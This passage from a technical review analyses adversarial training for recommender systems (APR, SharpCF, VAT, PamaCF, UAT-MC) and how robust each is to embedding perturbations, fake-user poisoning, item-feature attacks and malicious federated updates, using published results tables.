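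Anelli and colleagues interpret the overall result as AMF preserving half of what it had learned about users' personal preferences, but some of the remaining nDCG may come from item popularity alone. In He and colleagues' experiments, ranking items purely by popularity achieved 12% of AMF's nDCG@100 on Pinterest, 19% on Gowalla and 36% on Yelp. AMF kept 42% of its nDCG on Last.fm under BIM, but there is no popularity baseline for that dataset to compare it with.

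### Why the protection is only partial

Anelli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that APR protects only partly against iterative perturbations because He and colleagues designed it for single-step ones. The distance the perturbation covers and the length of the trained embeddings could also explain the result, and the published experiments give evidence about both.

If Anelli and colleagues trained AMF with He and colleagues' ε of 0.5, the training perturbations moved each vector by 0.5. In testing, 25 iterative steps could move it by up to 3.125. AMF may fail simply because its training never included perturbations that large. He and colleagues' results support this, since AMF's protection against a single step also weakened as the step got longer.

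For AMF too, 25 steps with ε near 0.1 did about as much damage as the single step. If AMF were especially vulnerable to recomputed gradients, the iterative perturbation should have done clearly more damage at such a similar distance. This doesn't settle what happens at larger distances, where recomputing the gradient made a large difference to the triple in the worked example.

He and colleagues found that APR increases the length of the embeddings, which reduces the impact of a perturbation of fixed size.

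Doubling every coordinate of a trained model makes all the scores four times as large but doesn't change the rankings. The worked triple now has a margin of 12, and a single step of 0.5 reduces it to 7.5, a loss of 38% compared with 67% for the original triple. BIM takes 16 steps instead of eight to bring the two items level. If the embeddings were three times their original length, BIM would need 24 steps, and after 25 the pair would be only just in the wrong order.

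Lengthening the vectors could therefore produce a pattern like AMF's, with strong protection against single-step perturbations and weaker protection against iterative ones. He and colleagues point out that scaling alone is a trivial solution that can't improve accuracy. AMF is more accurate than BPR-MF, so APR must do more than scale the vectors, but the accuracy gain doesn't show how much of AMF's robustness comes from scale.

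Interpolating between the published losses suggests that a step of 2 harmed AMF about as much as a step of 0.55 harmed BPR-MF on Gowalla, 0.7 on Yelp and 0.95 on Pinterest. If scale were the whole explanation, AMF's vectors would have to be roughly 3.6 times as long as those of BPR-MF on Gowalla, 2.8 times on Yelp and 2.1 times on Pinterest.

He and colleagues also plot the combined length of the user and item matrices for Gowalla, on an axis that runs from 500 to 2,500. Across 106,556 vectors, this implies a typical length between about 1 and 5.5. (The plotted values are unlikely to be squared lengths, because the vectors would then be at most about 0.15 long, and random noise of 0.4 would have been much larger than the vectors themselves.) A perturbation of 0.5 would be between a tenth and a half of a typical vector's length, which is not obviously "minimal".

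A direct test would multiply the BPR-MF embeddings by a constant until they are as long as AMF's, then run the same perturbations on both models, with no new training. Any remaining difference would come from something other than overall scale. Neither group reports such a test.

The same problem affects another account of why APR works. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) concludes that adversarial training favours flat minima, which are parameter settings where the loss stays low after a small shift, and that models with such minima generalise better. But at a fixed perturbation size, doubling the embeddings of the worked triple also makes the minimum look flatter. The single step raises the loss by 0.26 in the original triple and by less than 0.001 in the doubled one, although both models give the same ranking.

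Adversarial weight perturbation, a training method for image classifiers, accounts for scale by limiting the change to each layer in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. A similar limit would stop a recommender from gaining protection just by increasing the norms of its embeddings, and would make values of ε comparable across models.

### Training against many steps

An obvious response to iterative perturbations is to use them in training. In the third step of APR, the adversary would take L small steps instead of one, and the model would learn from the loss at the end point. Madry and colleagues, whose PGD method the recommender papers adopted, trained image classifiers this way. Anelli and colleagues leave defences against iterative perturbations to future work, as does Merra, and neither tries multi-step training.

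Adversarial training with iterative perturbations would take much more computation than APR. BPR computes one gradient per update. APR computes two, one of the ordinary loss, which also gives the direction of its single perturbation step, and one of the perturbed loss. With L steps, the total rises to L + 1, so 25 steps would require 26 gradients per update, 13 times as many as APR. Both groups' experiments ran for a thousand epochs. An implementation that doesn't reuse the first gradient would need one more per update with either method.

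The size of the perturbation is a harder problem. If the multi-step adversary has to stay within the L2 distance of 0.5 that the single step covers, the extra gradients would gain nothing in the worked triple, because no perturbation within that distance does more damage than the single step. A real model has many competing triples, so the adversary might find a more damaging perturbation there, but the experiment with ε near 0.1 suggests that the gain over short distances is small.

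If the adversary may instead use the whole box from the tests, it can move the vectors so far that training may break down. He and colleagues found that AMF's accuracy dropped dramatically when they trained it with single steps longer than about 1, and twenty-five steps in the box can cover three times that distance. Merra found that training with ε = 1 behaved quite differently from training with smaller values, although on Yelp it could still produce a model more accurate than BPR-MF. Increasing ε gradually might avoid the breakdown by giving the embeddings time to adapt, and He and colleagues mention adjusting ε during training as a possibility. But if the embeddings adapted mainly by growing longer, the model would pass the test without ranking any better.

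Related work has mostly tried to reduce computation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, developed for neural networks in general, normally takes a single normalised gradient step on the weights and trains on the loss at the shifted point, much like the second half of APR's objective. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* adapts this method to recommenders and is meant to add no computation to ordinary training. These methods aim to improve accuracy on new data, for which a rough estimate of the worst direction may be enough. Resisting a 25-step adversary is a stricter requirement. A fair trial of multi-step training would have to compare it with APR at the same L2 distance and embedding length, and report the effect on the long tail.

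## Later defences and attackers with more realistic access

Researchers who built on APR either kept its single gradient step or removed it, and focused on reducing the computation needed for training and choosing a better perturbation size. The survey *Robust Recommender System* lists three of the resulting methods, SharpCF, VAT and PamaCF, as defences that perturb parameters, but none of their main comparisons includes BIM or PGD on the embeddings. The SharpCF experiments include no attacks, and the VAT and PamaCF experiments test a different threat, fake users in the training data.

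### A penalty on changing scores

*Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* presents SharpCF, a method meant to keep APR's accuracy gains without computing its second gradient. The paper first tests APR with increasing weights λ on the perturbed loss, up to using that loss alone. Accuracy generally improved up to a weight of about 100 and then hardly changed, so the paper's analysis leaves out the ordinary loss.

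The perturbed loss equals the ordinary loss plus its sharpness, which is the amount by which the worst perturbation of length ρ can raise it. The straight-line approximation puts the sharpness at ρ‖∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient. Minimising the length of a gradient directly would require second derivatives. But an ordinary training step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖², so a fast-falling loss is a sign of a large gradient. SharpCF therefore penalises fast change. For a batch of B chosen user–item pairs, it minimises

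L(Θ) + (λ/B) Σ (s_now − s_past)²

where s_now is a pair's current score and s_past is its score three epochs earlier. The developers track only chosen items because the unchosen ones differ from epoch to epoch. They train with plain BPR for 200 epochs before adding the penalty.

| Dataset | nDCG@10: BPR | APR | SharpCF | Seconds per epoch: BPR | APR | SharpCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.3396 | 0.3705 | 0.4123 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
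| Gowalla | 0.1258 | 0.1375 | 0.1456 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0446 | 0.0477 | 0.0526 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.0223 | 0.0259 | 0.0294 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

SharpCF scored on average 18.1% higher than BPR and 6.82% higher than APR across all the accuracy measures used, and its training took little more than half as long as APR's.

The evidence on robustness is much weaker. SharpCF's developers moved each trained model's parameters along a random direction and plotted the loss, which rose more slowly for APR and SharpCF than for BPR. He et al. had already shown that random changes do little harm compared with changes along the gradient, so a slow rise in loss along a random direction doesn't show that a model would withstand even one adversarial step.

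There is also reason to expect SharpCF to protect less than APR. BPR keeps raising the scores of chosen items, partly by lengthening the embeddings. SharpCF's penalty slows this growth, whereas He and colleagues found that APR makes embeddings longer. If SharpCF's embeddings end up shorter, a perturbation of fixed length will change them by a larger proportion. SharpCF's developers don't report embedding lengths, so this remains a guess. The penalty also doesn't measure sharpness in the finished model, because it is zero once scores stop changing, however steep the loss is nearby.

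SharpCF's developers also report that APR and SharpCF improve recommendations of rarely chosen items, which seems to contradict Merra's finding that APR favours popular ones. However, the two studies define popularity differently. The developers put all items with fewer than 100 interactions in their lowest group. On Gowalla, where every place has at least 10 interactions and the average is 25, at most about 17% of places can have 100 or more. The lowest group therefore includes some of the most popular fifth of places, which Merra counts as the short head, and those places could account for an improvement in the group's average.

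### A different perturbation for each user

APR perturbs every user by the same distance. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) object that an attack with fake users affects only a minority of real users, so a single distance is too large for some or too small for others.

The researchers trained two recommenders on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 epochs and checked every 30 epochs which users had a promoted item in their top 50 recommendations. Most users never did, and almost nobody did at all ten checks. In the results shown for the graph-based recommender LightGCN, users with a low training loss were affected more often. Their explanation is that a model that fits a user's history closely also learns the false associations the attacker planted.

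Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is meant to give these well-fitted users larger perturbations. It multiplies a common size ρ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the user's loss, then takes APR's normalised gradient step. But the formula in the paper has the opposite effect. With ℓ for the user's loss and ℓ̄ for the average, the factor is

σ( ((ℓ − ℓ̄)/ℓ̄)^(−1) ).

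A user with half the average loss gets σ(−2), or 0.12, and a user with twice the average gets σ(1), or 0.73. A minus sign in place of the reciprocal would give 0.62 and 0.27, which matches the intention. The reciprocal may be a misprint, and Zhang and colleagues' published code should show which version they ran.

The same six researchers also developed PamaCF, which scales each user's perturbation according to the length of the user's embedding. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* multiplies ρ by σ((‖p_u‖ − m)/m), where m is the average length of all user embeddings. A user whose embedding has average length gets 0.5ρ, while half that length gives 0.38ρ and twice that length gives 0.73ρ.

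Longer vectors therefore get longer perturbations, but the shortest of these three vectors still has the largest perturbation relative to its length. Doubling every embedding in the model doubles both ‖p_u‖ and m, which leaves the factor unchanged, so each perturbation becomes half as large relative to its vector. Under PamaCF, a model can thus still gain protection simply by growing longer embeddings.

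The factor also complicates the developers' claim that PamaCF can use larger perturbations than APR. They compare ρ with APR's ε, but with ρ = 0.9 a user embedding of average length moves by only 0.45.

Theorems about a simplified system with one item and a loss that is linear in the scores support the design. Under certain conditions, one epoch of adversarial training leaves fewer wrong predictions than one epoch of ordinary training, and larger perturbations improve the bounds on the reduction in error, up to a maximum that depends on the user's vector length.

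Some of the theoretical advantage in the first result comes from taking a bigger training step, which an ordinary model could also do. The result holds even for a perturbation arbitrarily close to zero, where the adversarial loss is (1 + λ) times the ordinary loss. With λ = 1, this is the same as doubling the learning rate.

Other methods choose the perturbation differently. *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GaussAug, which draws random perturbations around the embedding and around the gradient direction, then trains on whichever gives the largest loss.

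Huang and colleagues' own method, for the video platform Kuaishou, uses random noise rather than worst-case perturbations. One model predicts how likely a user is to like a video, comment on it or follow its maker, and a second model combines these predictions into a ranking. The researchers estimate the size of the prediction error for each item by comparing past predictions with what users did. They add noise of that size to the predictions and train the second model to keep its ranking stable, except for pairs of items whose predicted order the noise has reversed.

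This noise affects a model's inputs rather than its embeddings, and no adversary chooses it, so resistance to it is not evidence of resistance to BIM. But measuring the disturbance first would also help with parameter tests. Researchers could record how far embeddings move during the routine updates that concern Anelli and colleagues, then use that distance to set ε instead of using 0.5.

### Fake users

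An attacker who can't read a recommender's parameters can still try to poison its training data by registering accounts that interact with a chosen item. The next round of training may then raise that item in real users' rankings.

Zhang and colleagues tested VAT and PamaCF against four such attacks. In the random attack, the fake users interact with the target items and with other items chosen at random. The bandwagon attack uses popular items instead of random ones. The DP and Rev attacks choose the fake histories by optimisation. The VAT experiments used five target items and an attack budget of 1%, which is about 300 fake accounts on Gowalla if the budget is a share of the real users.

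Both papers report the same results for the shared baselines on Gowalla, so one table can cover both defences. It shows what percentage of the users who had not interacted with the target item had it in their top 50. All the models use matrix factorisation, and the chance level is calculated here from the catalogue size.

| Model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
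| APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 |
| SharpCF | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 |
| VAT | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.103 |
| PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| Random ranking | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

PamaCF has the lowest rate in every column. APR does worse than no defence under three of the four attacks, and SharpCF does worse under all four. The results vary so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance. Under the random attack, for example, the rate is 0.201 ± 0.091 with APR and 0.148 ± 0.030 without a defence. On Yelp2018, APR lowered the success of all four attacks, while SharpCF made almost no difference.

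Resistance to parameter perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to fake users. In He and colleagues' experiments on their version of the Gowalla dataset, APR prevented most of the damage from a single-step perturbation.

The bottom row helps show how large these attacks were. The target items were so unpopular that, without an attack, they appeared in 0.000% of users' top 50s, after rounding. With 40,981 places in the catalogue, random ranking would put each of them in the top 50 for 0.122% of users, or about 36 of the 29,858. The random attack on an undefended model raised the number of users per item to about 44, close to the random-ranking level, and PamaCF reduced it to about 21.

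LightGCN was more vulnerable on Yelp2018. The Rev attack put the target items in the top 50 for 1.761% of users, about 13 times the chance level. VAT reduced this to 0.927% and APR to 1.139%.

Zhang and colleagues report that VAT cut attack success by an average of 21.53% compared with the best competing defence. For PamaCF, the corresponding figure is 44.92% in the paper's introduction and 49.92% in its results. The eleven reductions in the paper's table average 48.9%.

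They also adapted the DP attack to VAT. VAT protected better against the adapted attack than against the original, which they take as a sign of strength. But an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the original attack, so an adapted version that does less damage probably wasn't well optimised.

These attacks hardly reduced overall accuracy. The undefended model's Recall@20 on Gowalla was 11.35% with clean data and between 10.70% and 11.31% with poisoned data. Its nDCG@20 rose from 7.16% to 8.19% under the Rev attack, which neither paper explains. With clean data, PamaCF reached an nDCG@20 of 10.94%, 53% above the undefended model but only 3% above APR's 10.65%.

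Accuracy changed so little because the attacker's goal was to promote five items, which requires small changes to many users' lists and leaves most of each list unchanged. The experiments therefore can't show whether VAT or PamaCF would prevent the collapse in nDCG that BIM and PGD cause.

Poisoning also changes the parameters differently from BIM. The poisoned model is still trained to a low loss, on data that now include the fake users, whereas BIM raises the loss on the original data. To measure how much the two have in common, a tester could continue training one model on clean data and a copy of it on poisoned data, then compare the distance between their embeddings with the distance that BIM moves them.

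In more recent work, attackers use a parameter perturbation to plan their attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who have data on users' behaviour but don't know which recommender the platform runs. Such attackers train a stand-in model and design fake users that work against it, but these may not work as well against the platform's recommender. In one test on MovieLens 1M, an existing attack raised the target items' hit rate in the top ten by 32% on the stand-in but by only 16% to 22% on three other models.

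Xie and colleagues respond by perturbing the stand-in model's parameters, within a bound, in the direction that most weakens the attack. They then improve the fake users against this perturbed model, retrain and repeat. The perturbation uses a linear approximation much like the single step in APR, but the attacker runs it on their own computer to account for uncertainty about the real system. The platform's parameters change only if the platform trains on the fake accounts.

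### Image and text features

A seller can't edit a recommender's embeddings but controls a product's photograph and description. Multimodal recommenders extract a feature vector from each and use these vectors together with the item's learned embedding. Changing an item's features after training can therefore raise its ranking without any fake accounts.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) tested this in *Band Together* on Amazon product data with two recommenders. VBPR adds image and text features to a matrix-factorisation model, and MMGCN processes them through a graph network. The attacker knows the model's parameters and changes the features of one unpopular item to get it into as many users' top 50 recommendations as possible. The single-step version uses one gradient, and the PGD version uses ten.

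The defence, called UAT-MC, applies APR's method to the features. Nobody knows during training which item an attacker will promote, so UAT-MC treats every item as a possible target. For each triple, it perturbs the features of both the chosen and the unchosen item in the direction that raises the BPR loss, then trains on the ordinary and perturbed losses together. It limits the perturbation to each feature vector to 10% of that vector's length, a relative limit that is easier to interpret than ε = 0.5.

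UAT-MC also adds a term that rewards agreement between the image and text gradients. Xian and colleagues found that the users who most influence one gradient are largely different from those who most influence the other, so the two perturbations may point in different directions.

The table shows the average percentage of users whose top 50 includes the target item. The last column shows the loss of recall@10 from training with UAT-MC, calculated from the published no-attack scores.

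| Dataset and model | No attack | Single step | PGD | PGD with UAT-MC | Recall@10 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667 | 3.865 | 4.111 | 1.544 | 5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622 | 1.747 | 3.399 | 0.519 | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025 | 6.547 | 7.253 | 0.026 | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024 | 0.266 | 0.572 | 0.041 | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036 | 1.335 | 1.419 | 0.038 | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014 | 1.886 | 9.035 | 0.032 | 8% |

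Without a defence, the attacks were far more effective than the fake users on Gowalla. In VBPR on Sports, they raised the average target from about a tenth of the chance level to about 27 times chance. UAT-MC blocked nearly all of the effect in five of the six cases, but not in VBPR on Baby. Unlike APR, it made recommendations less accurate when there was no attack.

These trials also come closer than the embedding experiments to a fair comparison of single-step and multi-step attacks. Both attacks have the same stated budget, and PGD's ten steps add up to only 1.25 times that budget. In Anelli and colleagues' experiments, 25 steps could travel more than six times as far as the single step.

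With the budgets matched, the benefit of iteration depended heavily on the model. In VBPR, PGD's hit rates were only 6% to 11% higher than those of the single-step attack. In MMGCN, they were about twice as high on Baby and Sports and almost five times as high on Clothing. This is probably because VBPR's scores are close to linear in one item's features, so the gradient changes little as the attacker perturbs them, while in a graph network it can change much more.

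This doesn't show how much iteration adds when an adversary perturbs all the embeddings of a matrix-factorisation model. That perturbation moves both vectors in each inner product, and the user's gradient can reverse, as it did in the worked triple. An attacker who promotes one item while the users' vectors stay almost fixed won't encounter that reversal.

UAT-MC trains with single steps but also held up against PGD, while AMF lost far more accuracy to PGD than to a single step. This could be because UAT-MC's training perturbations apparently covered the same distance as the test perturbations, and AMF's probably didn't.

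The benefit of coordination is harder to explain. Making the gradients agree raised the attacks' hit rates on the undefended models by less than 4% in every case, but adding this coordination to the training of VBPR on Clothing cut PGD's hit rate from 0.306% to 0.038%. Stronger attacks during training are therefore unlikely to be the whole reason the defence improved so much.

Xian and colleagues change the extracted features directly, which a seller can't do. A seller would need a photograph that still looks normal and produces the desired features, and such a photograph might not exist for a given 10% change. But small changes to pixels can also move a neural network's features a long way, so a defence trained on feature changes of up to 10% may offer little protection against an attack on the photograph itself.

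### Repeated updates in federated recommendation

The realistic setting most like BIM is federated recommendation, where users' devices do part of the training. In a common design, each device keeps its user's embedding and history private. The server sends out the item embeddings, the devices return proposed changes to them, and the server averages those changes. In every round, a malicious participant can return a change that raises the loss.

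A server can limit the L2 length of each update. This slows an attack but does not limit the total change, whereas BIM keeps every coordinate within ε of its trained value. Suppose the limit is 1 and 1% of the participants are malicious. Together they can shift an item's embedding by at most 0.01 per round, so moving it by 0.5 would take at least 50 rounds, even if no honest update pushed it back. BIM moves an embedding 0.125 in each step.

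The participants also know less than the adversary in the parameter tests. The gradient for an item's embedding depends on the embeddings of the users who chose it, and those stay on other people's devices, so an attacker would have to estimate them.

| Setting | What the attacker changes | Usual goal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM or PGD on parameters | All user and item embeddings, after training | Degrade every ranking | Size of the change to each coordinate |
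| Fake users | Training data | Promote chosen items | Number of accounts and interactions |
| Item features | One item's image and text features, after training | Promote that item | Size of the change to each feature vector |
| Federated updates | Item embeddings, during training | Promote items or degrade rankings | Length of each update and share of participants |

An attack on federated training that aims to degrade every ranking would have the same goal as the BIM and PGD tests, and its results could be compared with the same chance level. But honest devices keep training the model during the attack, which counteracts the malicious updates. A perturbation applied to a finished model is not counteracted in this way, so it may do damage that the same number of malicious updates could not.
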